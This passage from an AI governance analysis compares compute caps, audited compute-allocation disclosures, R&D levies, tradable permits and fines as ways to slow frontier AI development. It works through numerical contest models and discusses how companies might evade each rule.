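felipecalerof leaves the level of the caps open. They would rise over time, either on a schedule or by decision of a central body, and the regulator could tighten them if it saw signs of danger. The length of the accounting period also matters. If a company may use an average of 150,000 chips for R&D over a year, it could run 600,000 for three months and then stop. Quarterly limits would prevent such bursts, though they would give researchers less freedom to plan.

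### Minimum shares and a maximum share

The AI Futures Project has published two versions of its allocation rule. The August 2026 version suggests minimum shares of 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities R&D. The safety share would start at about 5% and rise to 25% once the government was satisfied that this share was producing safety research without much capability research.

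To avoid arguments over what counts as safety, the company would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from that share. Approved exceptions would protect details such as its models' architecture, and researchers could ask outside auditors for more exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

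Publishing safety research might lead researchers to avoid using the company's best code in their experiments for fear of leaking it, and tests on older code are less informative about the newest models. Safety research would also advance capabilities to some extent. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that this effect equals that of another 5% of compute, so the effective share for capabilities is closer to 10%.

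In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed limiting capabilities R&D directly. The version on the AI Futures Project's blog (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests capping it at 15% of compute from January 2027, with the rest going to uses such as serving customers and safety research. A direct limit gives up the main advantage of the August rule, because auditors would have to distinguish capabilities research from other uses of compute.

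Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate capabilities work from other work. A good definition should make progress slow down when companies do less of what it covers. It should still work when companies rename or rearrange their projects, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting all work at an AI company as capabilities would meet these conditions but leave no room for safety research or serving customers. They therefore allow some exclusions and accept that the definition will sometimes count harmless work, which they consider a smaller mistake than missing work that speeds up AI. If the line proved too hard to draw, the rule could stop excluding narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

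### From computer logs to an audited figure

Dean and Larsen call their reporting system Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. It begins with a database of every job that runs on a company's chips. For a research job, the entry lists the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It also identifies any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it launched, so auditors can trace a chain of automated research back to its source. For a job that serves a customer, the entry lists the customer's account, the model and the amount of text, and records whether the company later trains on the output. It also includes the conversation, unless the customer's contract requires the company to keep no data.

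The company then converts its chips to a common unit, such as the computing power of one H100. Suppose it uses 100,000 new chips for research and 300,000 H100s for everything else. If each new chip equals three H100s, research takes 50% of the total. If the company claims that each equals only two, research appears to take 40%. Every disclosure would therefore have to state the conversion rates.

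AI models and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The capabilities group would include research that helps both safety and capabilities, as well as internal inference that supports capabilities work. The company would also estimate how much of its compute is idle, for example because it keeps spare chips ready or hasn't started using new ones.

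Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with output that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
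| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Counted as capabilities | 66% | 20% |

The last row adds the customer output used for training to capabilities R&D. Even after the change, this company would exceed a 15% cap and have to move another 5% of its compute.

The company would publish such a breakdown every two weeks or so, along with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as non-capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in that category went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would fall to about 45%. These odds assume that a reader could recognise a misclassified project from the company's own description.

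Companies would need to face consequences for false reports. Dean and Larsen suggest companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in their financial reports, where misstatements carry real liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully to protect themselves.

An outside auditor would verify each disclosure, because public statements from AI companies are otherwise hard to check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* audited 61 claims from 12 developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21% of them from the information the companies had released. Those claims were about models rather than compute, so the percentage may not apply to compute disclosures, but a compute breakdown without its underlying logs would be at least as hard to check.

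In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives the auditor two tasks: checking that the compute it can see is doing what the company claims, and checking that the company has no other compute. The second task requires an inventory of chips, including rented ones. Lifland argues that other kinds of pacing rule need the same checks. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, for example, an auditor would have to know that no hidden chips were running the new model to do research.

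Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that with more thorough auditing, the error could be about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%. Nobody has yet tested the system on a company that was trying to cheat.

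The August proposal relies more on people. Auditors would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers might suffice if penalties were harsh enough, since hiding a large research programme would require many people to stay silent. Verification between governments that distrust each other would have to meet a higher standard. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that checking only broad totals, such as the split between training and inference, would be enough for an agreement between countries like the US and China.

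### Fixed, rising and proportional caps

A cap can stay at one level, rise on a schedule or follow the size of the company. The choice matters more as compute grows. Suppose a developer has the equivalent of one million H100s and uses 660,000 of them for capabilities R&D, the same 66% as in Dean and Larsen's example. A new rule caps that use at 150,000. Suppose the developer's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumed in his model. The table shows how many chips, in thousands, it could use for capabilities R&D under each type of cap.

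| Thousands of H100-equivalents | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total compute | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Fixed cap | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Cap that rises 10% every six months | 150 | 165 | 182 | 200 |
| Proportional cap of 15% | 150 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |

Under the proportional cap, the company is back to its original 660,000 research chips after about 13 months and has nearly twice as many after 18 months. Without the cap, it could by then have used 5.3 million chips for capabilities, so the cap still has an effect, but it cannot hold research at a fixed level. If total compute doubled only once a year, the company would need about 26 months to return to 660,000 research chips.

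A proportional cap also gives companies a reason to buy chips. To gain one more chip for capabilities research under a 15% cap, a developer must acquire about 6.7 chips, and it can earn money from the others by serving customers. The stricter August rule leaves 5% for capabilities research, so each extra chip for that research requires 20 new ones, at least 14 of which must serve customers. In principle the company would eventually run out of customers, though Anthropic's unmet demand suggests this may not happen soon.

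If the total includes idle chips, a company could buy old hardware, leave it unused and claim a larger research allowance. For example, a developer with one million working chips and an allowance of 150,000 for capabilities research could raise that allowance to 180,000 by adding the equivalent of 200,000 idle chips. Leaving idle chips out of the total would prevent this.

A fixed cap avoids both problems and is easier to understand, but the largest developers would have to cut back sharply, while smaller ones could keep growing until they reached the same level. felipecalerof warns that this would let followers catch up, which would increase some of the risks. A proportional cap would preserve the leader's advantage, and companies with the money to build more data centres could extend it. A rising cap is a compromise that gives companies some room to grow, and the regulator can decide how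 much, regardless of how many chips each one buys.

### Ways around a cap

The most obvious way to evade a limit on each company is to split into several companies. If the cap is 150,000 research chips, a developer that splits into three could use 450,000. To prevent this, felipecalerof would count related companies together. Casper and colleagues also treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that one company could not train half a model and pass it to another to finish.

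A recent US rule shows how this can work in law, although it limits exports rather than research. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes the rule, which the Commerce Department issued in November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule covers any firm whose ultimate parent is Chinese, as well as intermediaries that knowingly serve such firms. A data centre that refuses to identify its customers is suspected of a violation. ChinaTalk doubts that the government will enforce the rule firmly. The parent-company test would also not settle every case involving frontier developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, but neither is its parent, so a regulator would need to decide whether such ties were close enough to count their compute together.

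Discounted cloud deals are mainly a problem for caps measured in money. If a cloud provider charged a developer $6 billion for computing worth $10 billion and took shares in return, the developer would appear to have spent only $6 billion. Valuing the computing at market prices, as Casper and colleagues would for services whose exact cost is unclear, would count the full $10 billion. Counting operations or chip-hours instead of money would also remove the advantage of the discount. Either method would put Google, which owns many of its chips, on equal terms with a developer that rents them.

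A developer can also hide the compute itself by making deals outside its own data centres. It could ask a partner to run experiments and send back the results, and the work would not appear in the developer's own logs. Dean and Larsen count this use of external compute among the attacks that worry them most. The proposed remedy is to require the company to state in each disclosure that it has not done this, so that a false statement would expose it to liability. Casper and colleagues recommend counting both money and compute, partly because an outside service may leave no record of chip-hours but usually produces an invoice. An auditor could also look for unexplained payments, though a barter arrangement might leave no record of either payments or chip-hours.

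Companies could evade the cap by relabeling research as customer service. A developer might open an account for a friendly company, let it test new training methods and record the work as ordinary customer use. felipecalerof suggests a rough check that subtracts the compute used for inference from the company's total and compares the remainder with the R&D it reports. This fails if the inference figure is false. Logs that link each job to an account would help, and so would auditors who could investigate large customers. Enforcement would be weakest for accounts whose conversations the company doesn't keep, because auditors could see how much compute these customers used but not what they used it for.

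Relabelling capabilities work as safety research may be even easier, because much of it is both. Dean and Larsen note that this can happen without anyone lying, since researchers naturally describe their projects in whatever way the rule favours. The August proposal discourages relabelling through publication, and the November proposal relies on a broad definition and random samples. Publication seems harder to evade, because a company would gain little from mislabelling work that its rivals could read.

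A cap on R&D compute also creates a market for outsourced data generation. An outside firm could run a model millions of times, select the best answers and sell them to the developer as training data. Under the August rule, the AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. The other designs would count such data instead. felipecalerof includes money spent on outside models if the results benefit the company's R&D, and Dean and Larsen add customer output to the capabilities total when the company trains on it. A ban is simpler to enforce, because an auditor only has to find the data, not estimate the compute behind it. However, sellers could claim that people wrote machine-generated text, which is often hard to disprove.

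Finally, companies could stockpile data and models before the rule takes effect. The AI Futures Project considers this one of the biggest weaknesses of a complete pause on training, and it also applies to a cap. If the government announced a limit of 150,000 research chips three months in advance, a developer that used 300,000 chips to generate data during those months would start with as much data as its full allowance could produce in six months. None of the designs fully solves this. A regulator could backdate the rule and count recent data and models against the first year's allowance, much as Casper and colleagues would count a developer's own recent releases. It could also shorten the notice period, though companies could still stockpile during the months of public debate before the law passed. The advantage would probably fade with time, since data from older models becomes less useful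 as newer ones improve.

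## Levies that rise with spending

Unlike a cap, a levy lets a developer spend more if it pays a charge, so the developer has to decide whether the extra research is worth the added cost. The levies on AI research in this section are all proposals, some based on money spent and others on compute used.

### Pigou's tax

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax can correct for external costs, such as factory smoke that dirties a town. The ideal rate equals the marginal external cost, which is the harm each additional unit of the activity does to others. Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million from an experiment that would do $80 million of expected harm to others. It would run the experiment if untaxed but cancel it if it had to pay $80 million. It would still run one that earned $100 million and did the same harm, because the gain is larger than the damage.

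A levy set to match the expected harm from AI spending works only if somebody can estimate that harm. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, find that harm is difficult to estimate even for the water that data centres use, since a gallon matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. For catastrophic risks from frontier AI, they call the probability and the expected harm "inherently speculative". Yet the right levy depends heavily on the probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If another $1 billion of research raised its probability by one in 10,000, the expected harm would be $1 billion and the right levy would be 100%. If the probability rose by one in 100,000, the right levy would be 10%, and if it rose by one in 1,000, the levy would be 1,000%. Nobody has evidence that could settle which of these estimates is closest.

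The damage also depends on who spends the money. A company that first reaches a dangerous capability probably adds more risk than one that matches it a year later, but under a single levy rate both would pay the same. A carbon tax can use one rate because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. Regulators of AI would probably have to decide how much research they can accept, then look for rates that keep developers near that level.

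### A flat levy and a tiered levy

In the contest between three developers for a $90 billion prize, each developer spends $20 billion if there is no levy, because at that point another dollar of spending adds one dollar to its expected winnings. A 50% levy on all spending raises the cost of that extra dollar to $1.50. Each developer therefore spends only 20/1.5 = $13.3 billion and pays $6.7 billion in levy.

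The developer still pays $20 billion in total and still has a one in three chance of winning, so its expected profit does not change. Money that would have paid for the race goes to the government instead, and the companies that would have sold the developers chips and computing lose those sales.

The levy could instead be 0% on the first $10 billion, 50% on spending between $10 billion and $15 billion, and 150% on anything above. At $13.3 billion another dollar still costs $1.50, so each developer stops at the same point as before. But it pays the levy only on the last $3.3 billion, so it owes $1.7 billion. The rate on the next dollar determines how much a developer spends, while the rates on all the earlier dollars determine how much the government collects.

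The two levies differ more when the prize grows.

| Per developer, billions of dollars | No levy | Flat 50% levy | Tiered levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 90: spending | 20 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Prize of 90: levy paid | 0 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Prize of 90: expected profit | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Prize of 180: spending | 40 | 26.7 | 16 |
| Prize of 180: levy paid | 0 | 13.3 | 4 |
| Prize of 180: expected profit | 20 | 20 | 40 |

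When the prize doubles, spending also doubles under the flat levy, but under the tiered levy developers spend only slightly more than $15 billion, the threshold where the 150% rate begins. Above this last threshold, however, spending again grows in proportion to the prize. If the prize tripled to $270 billion, each developer would spend $24 billion, and the regulator would need another tier to keep spending lower.

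A tiered levy works much like a cap at its thresholds. For any prize between about $101 billion and $169 billion, each developer would spend exactly $15 billion, because an extra dollar of spending would be worth more than the $1.50 it costs below that threshold but less than the $2.50 it costs above it. Faivre and Cen warn that companies often respond to such thresholds by restructuring. A developer that split in two could claim the untaxed $10 billion twice, unless the rule counted related companies together.

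A levy would also give developers a reason to hide spending. A developer spending $13.3 billion would save 50 cents in levy by hiding a dollar. It would gain the same 50 cents by hiding a dollar under a hard cap at that level, so in this case a levy is no easier to enforce. If the prize doubled, however, the developer would gain $2 by hiding a dollar under the cap, but only $1.50 under the tiered levy.

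When developers are unequal, a flat levy reduces their spending by the same proportion and leaves their odds of winning unchanged. A tiered levy falls mainly on the biggest spender and brings the others closer to it. Smaller firms would welcome that, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a closer race can be more dangerous.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

felipecalerof argues that caps suit dangers that arrive suddenly, such as loss of control over a model, because the aim is to stay below a certain point. Levies suit harms that grow gradually and that society can adapt to if it has time, such as disruption to people's work. A levy also allows the most valuable research to continue and prices out the rest. felipecalerof concedes that this advantage disappears if the research companies value most is also the most dangerous, which could be true of efforts to automate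 AI research.

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator should set a price for an activity or fix its quantity. A regulator who knew everything could get the same result either way, because for every quantity there is a price that leads firms to choose it. In reality, regulators do not know exactly how much it costs firms to comply, so a price may lead firms to do more or less than the regulator wanted, and a fixed quantity may turn out far too expensive or needlessly lax.

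Applied to AI, the quantity is restraint, or the amount by which developers cut their R&D spending. Weitzman's result is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2(C″)²)

| Symbol | Meaning here |
|---|---|
| Δ | Expected advantage of a levy over a cap, in money |
| B″ | Slope of the marginal benefit of restraint. It is negative if each further cut prevents less harm than the one before |
| C″ | Slope of the marginal cost of restraint. It is positive because developers give up their least valuable research first |
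| σ² | Variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost, meaning the average of the squared error |

A levy is better than a cap when the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve (Δ above zero), and a cap is better when the reverse is true. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, finds that under certain conditions each country can apply this rule to its own costs and benefits, even when pollution crosses borders and governments react to one another.

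Suppose a regulator wants developers to cut R&D by $10 billion. It expects the last billion cut to cost them $1 billion in lost profit, after counting the money they save, and each further billion to cost $0.1 billion more than the one before. Its estimate of this marginal cost is equally likely to be $0.50 per dollar too high or too low, so σ² is 0.25. A levy of $1 on each dollar of R&D would produce the intended cut on average. But developers would cut only $5 billion if research turned out to be more valuable than the regulator thought, and $15 billion if it was less valuable.

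| | Gradual harm | Sudden harm |
|---|---|---|
| B″ | −0.02 | −0.5 |
| C″ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Δ | $1 billion | −$5 billion |
| Better tool | Levy | Cap |

When harm is gradual, a spending cut of the wrong size does little damage, and under a levy developers don't have to give up research that proves very valuable. But a cut that falls $5 billion short could be disastrous if harm is sudden. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that requires a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would be efficient, but too few planes might turn up, so ordering the number needed is better.

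The formula therefore supports felipecalerof's claim, provided the regulator knows roughly where the danger begins. If it doesn't, the formula can favour a levy instead. Suppose disaster follows once yearly spending passes some level, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $10 billion and $30 billion. Each additional billion within that range adds five percentage points to the risk. The expected marginal harm is then constant, so B″ is zero and a levy is better, even though the disaster itself would be sudden. But for a $10 trillion catastrophe, the levy would have to be $500 for every dollar of research, which amounts to a ban.

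The regulator's errors about costs and benefits may be linked, which seems a better argument for a cap than suddenness alone. Weitzman assumes that these errors are unrelated. That is plausible for air pollution, where the costs depend on technology and the benefits partly on the weather, but less plausible for AI. If models began to automate much of their own development, research would become more profitable and more dangerous at the same time. Under a levy, developers would then cut back least when restraint mattered most. In the example with gradual harm, if every error in the marginal cost came with an equal error in the marginal benefit, the levy's $1 billion advantage would become a $1.5 billion disadvantage.

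The formula has limits as a guide to catastrophes. Bourany (2023) explains in *Price vs Quantity* that the derivation treats marginal costs and benefits as straight lines near the regulator's target, so it is most reliable for small errors. The formula also compares only a single price with a single quantity. Weitzman chose these because they are simple and common, and mentions a two-tiered price as one of the alternatives. An escalating levy can match the harm more closely than a single rate because it charges little where research is fairly safe and much more where it is not. Adding a hard cap above the levy, as felipecalerof proposes, makes the last tier of spending unavailable at any price.

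Weitzman also notes that the choice between a levy and a cap matters less if regulators can revise the rule quickly, and that practical problems can outweigh the theory. A regulator can sometimes check easily whether a firm has passed a limit but not by how much. A levy would then be harder to run than a cap, because auditors would need to know the exact spending of every developer in the taxed range.

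### How investors can erode a levy

Frontier developers pay for much of their research with investors' money, so a levy restrains them only if investors refuse to cover it. As models improve, the expected prize grows and investors become willing to pay more. In the three-developer contest, doubling the prize raises spending under the flat levy to $26.7 billion each, more than developers spent before the levy. The regulator would have to raise the rate from 50% to 200% to bring spending back to $13.3 billion each.

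Anthropic's accounts suggest how quickly this could happen. A 50% levy on its research compute would have cost the company about $3 billion in the first half of 2026 if it had not cut back. Its revenue in those six months was $15.1 billion higher than a year earlier.

Cheaper computing also weakens a levy charged as a percentage of spending. If the price of compute fell by a third, a developer paying a 50% levy would pay the same for each operation as it did before the levy existed. A fixed charge per operation would remain more effective, though it would not rise as the prize grew.

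felipecalerof sees some merit in this erosion. Under a fixed cap, progress in chips and algorithms accumulates as an overhang, which companies could release quickly once the cap ended. Under a levy, developers use some of that progress along the way, because they buy more research as it becomes more valuable. The same process weakens the brake over time. Regulators could raise the rates on a schedule, or tie them to a measure such as how fast models improve. But a schedule depends on forecasts, and the rise in AI revenue in 2026 suggests that such forecasts could be badly wrong.

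### Which proposals would slow AI

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* separates supporters of AI taxes who want to slow the spread of AI from those who want to replace the revenue governments would lose if AI took over much human work. A tax that suits one group may do little for the other.

felipecalerof's levy on R&D compute is meant to slow development. It would start above the amount that small companies use and rise ever more steeply towards the hard cap. felipecalerof does not suggest specific rates and would adjust them as evidence about the risks emerged.

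To address job losses, felipecalerof proposes a different tax on the use of AI, with higher rates for more capable models. The reasoning is that weaker models mostly help workers, while stronger ones may replace them. This may not be true, so the tax would depend on what happens in the labour market. Regulators would also struggle to rank models by capability. If the tax were too high, companies could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

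Data taxation would charge developers according to the data they use for training. A flat fee per byte would penalize harmless projects that need a lot of data, such as research on genomes. One version therefore multiplies the amount of data by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and exempts small totals. If the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text were $1 billion, the tax at the same rate on a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents.

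This tax would also aim to slow AI, but it is close to a tax on single training runs, because a run's compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data. The exemption would leave untaxed many of the smaller experiments that, by Epoch AI's estimate, account for most of OpenAI's R&D compute. Developers could also respond by doing more computation on each piece of data.

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, draws on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to distinguish two kinds of "compute tax". One taxes the stock of chips and data centres, and the other taxes the flow of AI services they produce. Albrecht quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who calls a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Other supporters, including Andrew Yang, want the money for a universal basic income. Both goals differ from slowing frontier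 research. A tax on all chips would cost a developer the same whether it used them for experiments or for customers, so it would provide no reason to move compute from one to the other.

Token taxes are meant mainly to raise revenue. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies price their models' output by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on tokens that companies sell to final consumers. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe 10 cents on every $1 of tokens it sold. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

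Cloud providers would check the token counts in up to three stages, starting with tests that do not require access to the model's inner workings. If those failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on computing operations. That low risk suits their purpose, but it also makes a token tax a poor way to slow the race. A developer's own experiments involve no sale, so they would not be taxed, and serving customers would become slightly less profitable compared with research. The tax might slow research indirectly, because developers with lower revenue have less to invest.

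Tradable permits combine a cap with a price. *Prices versus quantities*, a comparison of the two approaches in environmental policy, associates such quantity rules with the economist John Dales, who wrote about them in 1968. Suppose regulators issued permits for $40 billion of R&D spending to the three developers and let them trade. If no developer could influence the permit price, each would again spend $13.3 billion, and the right to spend a dollar would sell for 50 cents. If the prize doubled, trading would raise the permit price to $2 and total spending would stay at $40 billion, whereas under a levy the regulator would have to raise the rate to hold spending at that level.

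The most detailed permit scheme for AI, in Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), is meant to save energy and help small companies rather than slow the race, so it would apply only to inference. Bornstein and Bedi consider a limit on all computing for AI development too harsh. Each company would receive free permits based on how much computing it does and on a benchmark for energy use per operation. A company that used 20% less energy than the benchmark could sell a fifth of its permits or perform 25% more operations.

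Free permits still discourage use, because a company that uses one gives up the chance to sell it. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company performs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations without permits and (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)) with them, where a is the cost of an operation, b is the price of a permit for it, and k describes how performance responds to compute. If k is 1 and a permit costs as much as the operation itself, computing falls by 29%. The proof assumes that each company receives a fixed number of permits. But under the proposed scheme, companies that do more computing would receive more permits, which weakens the incentive and allows total computing to grow.

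felipecalerof doubts that permits suit frontier research, because an operation at a frontier developer is not as harmless as one at a start-up. If a start-up sold its permits to OpenAI, total compute would stay the same but the danger might rise. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* supports the general point, finding that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A rich developer could also buy permits to keep them from its rivals. And if companies could save permits from year to year, one of them might use several years' worth in a sudden burst.

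| Proposal | What it counts | Main aim | Effect on frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| felipecalerof's levy | R&D compute above a threshold | Slow AI development | Direct |
| Data tax | Training data and model size | Slow AI development | Large training runs, but fewer of the experiments |
| Compute tax | Chips, data centres or AI services | Slow automation or raise revenue | Depends on the version, and no special charge on research |
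| Token tax of Irwin and colleagues | Tokens sold to final consumers | Raise revenue | Indirect, through lower sales |
| Permits of Bornstein and Bedi | Power used for inference | Save energy and help small firms | Little, since training is exempt |

Politicians have so far concentrated on revenue and on the side effects of data centres. Virginia's lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. It is not levied on research spending or compute. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. Because it would be levied only once, this tax would not make later experiments more expensive.

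### Economists' objections to compute taxes

Albrecht's main objection comes from a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who found that governments should avoid taxing goods that businesses use to make other goods. Drug companies, weather services and banks all use compute, so a tax on it would raise their costs and shrink the economy before the government had anything to redistribute. Korinek and Lockwood, whom Reason Foundation quotes, compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Irwin and colleagues follow the same logic when they exempt sales to businesses from their token tax. Albrecht thinks this exemption effectively makes it a sales tax.

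The Diamond-Mirrlees result is a good argument against taxing all compute to raise money. It is a weaker argument against a levy that corrects a harm, because it does not rule out charging for damage to other people. Albrecht accepts Pigou's principle but thinks it is unclear whether it calls for a tax or a subsidy, because companies learn from one another's work on chips and models, and AI enables inventions that its makers do not profit from. A levy limited to frontier R&D would avoid taxing banks and weather services directly, but it would still fall on work from which other companies learn a great deal. Its supporters have to believe that the danger outweighs those benefits, which is hard to prove because the danger is hard to measure.

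Albrecht also cites research by the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd against taxing capital. A tax on data centres would discourage companies from building them, and workers could end up paying through lower wages. An R&D levy would apply to how a developer uses its chips, not to the chips themselves, so the developer could avoid it by using them to serve customers. Investment would probably still fall somewhat, since developers seem to regard research as one of the best uses of their chips.

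Compute is also hard to define. Albrecht asks whether the tax would cover video games or a phone's spelling corrections, and predicts that every exemption would attract lobbyists. A high threshold would exclude nearly all such cases, though developers would still argue over what counts as R&D. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing quantities that are easy to observe, such as electricity or unusually high profits. These taxes are simpler to collect, but a tax on profits would not make one kind of research more expensive than another.

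Korinek, whom Albrecht quotes, expects a compute tax to raise little money, which hardly matters if the levy is meant to slow the race. In the three-developer example, the tiered levy restrains spending as much as the flat one but collects a quarter as much money. Albrecht's warning that training would move to countries with lower taxes is more serious, because a levy cannot slow training done where it does not apply.

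Faivre and Cen also warn that a company may treat the levy as a fee that entitles it to carry on, which is unacceptable if the harm is irreversible, and that it may pass the cost on to its customers. Higher prices would reduce demand for AI services, so they could make a tax on AI use more effective, but they would do little to slow research that customers never see. The companies that pay the levy would also have the money and expertise to lobby for exemptions. On the other hand, Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, though the president could still veto them. Most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

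### Where the money could go

Even a levy that is small relative to a national budget would be large compared with US spending on AI oversight. The tiered levy in the example raises $5 billion from three developers. That is 500 times the $10 million that, according to Faivre and Cen, the 2026 federal budget set aside at most for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models. Tobacco companies already finance part of their own regulation through fees to the Food and Drug Administration.

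The government could also spend the money on safety research, retraining for workers who lose their jobs, or help with electricity bills near data centres. Faivre and Cen point out that the law would have to reserve the revenue for these purposes, or Congress could spend it on something else. The drawback is that needs may change faster than the law.

Returning the money to the developers might reduce their opposition, but sharing it equally among the three would weaken the levy. Each would get back a third of every extra dollar it paid, so the flat 50% levy would work like a 33% levy, and each developer would spend $15 billion instead of $13.3 billion. A fixed payment that did not depend on the developer's own spending would avoid this.

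Whoever received the levy's revenue would want it to continue. A levy that stopped the race would collect almost nothing, so a government that relied on the money for worker benefits or a basic income might hesitate to raise the rates. Spending it on one-time costs, such as building up testing laboratories, would reduce that reluctance.

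## Flat fines and penalties that grow with the breach

A levy leaves extra research legal, whereas a fine punishes a developer for breaking a limit. A flat fine affects only whether a developer breaks the limit, while a penalty that grows with the breach also affects how far the developer exceeds it.

### Three developers and a $12 billion limit

In the contest between three developers for a $90 billion prize, each spends $20 billion if there are no rules. Suppose a regulator limits each of them to $12 billion. If all three comply, each has a one-in-three chance of winning and expects a profit of $18 billion. If one breaks the limit while the others comply, its expected profit in billions is

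90 × x/(x + 24) − x

where x is what it spends. This profit is highest, at $21.05 billion, when the developer spends about $22.5 billion. Breaking the limit therefore gains it $3.05 billion.

Any flat fine below that amount fails to deter a breach, even if the regulator detects every one. A developer facing a fine of $2.5 billion still gains $0.55 billion by breaking the limit. Once it accepts the fine, it has no reason to stop at $13 billion or $15 billion, because spending more doesn't raise the fine. It spends $22.5 billion, the same as it would with no fine.

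A fine too small to deter every developer may still deter some. Breaking the limit is less profitable when rivals are breaking it too, so the number of violators falls in steps as the fine rises.

| Flat fine, billions of dollars | Developers that break the limit | Total spending | Fines collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 54.8 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 46.5 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

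A marginal penalty charges a developer for each dollar it spends over the limit. When all three developers spend up to the $12 billion limit, another dollar adds about $1.67 to a developer's expected winnings, a profit of about 67 cents. A penalty of 67 cents per excess dollar removes that profit, so no developer goes over the limit. If the regulator sets the penalty at only 30 cents, each developer spends about $15.4 billion, which is over the limit but well below the $20 billion it would spend with no penalty.

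The difference matters more if the prize is larger than the regulator thought. If it doubles to $180 billion, the gain from being the only developer to break the limit rises from $3.05 billion to $24.5 billion, so the flat fine would have to be eight times as large. With a fine of $3.5 billion, all three developers would break the limit and spend $40 billion each, the same as with no limit. A marginal penalty of 67 cents per dollar over the limit would hold them to $24 billion each, and a penalty of $2.33 would hold them to the $12 billion limit.

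In this calculation, a marginal penalty costs a developer the same as a tiered levy that starts at $12 billion, but a developer that pays the penalty has broken the law and may face other sanctions.

### The chance of being caught

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, treats offenders as people who weigh their gain against the punishment they expect. If they don't mind risk, the expected punishment is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the regulator detects half of all breaches, the flat fine in the example must therefore be about $6.1 billion. If it detects one in ten, the fine must be $30.5 billion, nearly twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The marginal penalty would have to rise in the same proportion, from 67 cents to $1.33 or $6.67.

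Inspections cost the government money, while raising a fine costs it almost nothing. Becker's reasoning therefore seems to support few inspections and enormous fines. Applying this approach to AI developers would be risky, because courts may refuse to impose a $30 billion fine and a mistaken one could ruin an innocent company.

The chance of detection may also grow with the breach, since a huge training run is harder to hide than a small one. If each extra $1 billion of spending raised that chance by five percentage points, the expected fine under a flat $6 billion penalty would rise by $300 million for each extra billion, which is equivalent to a marginal penalty of 30 cents per dollar.

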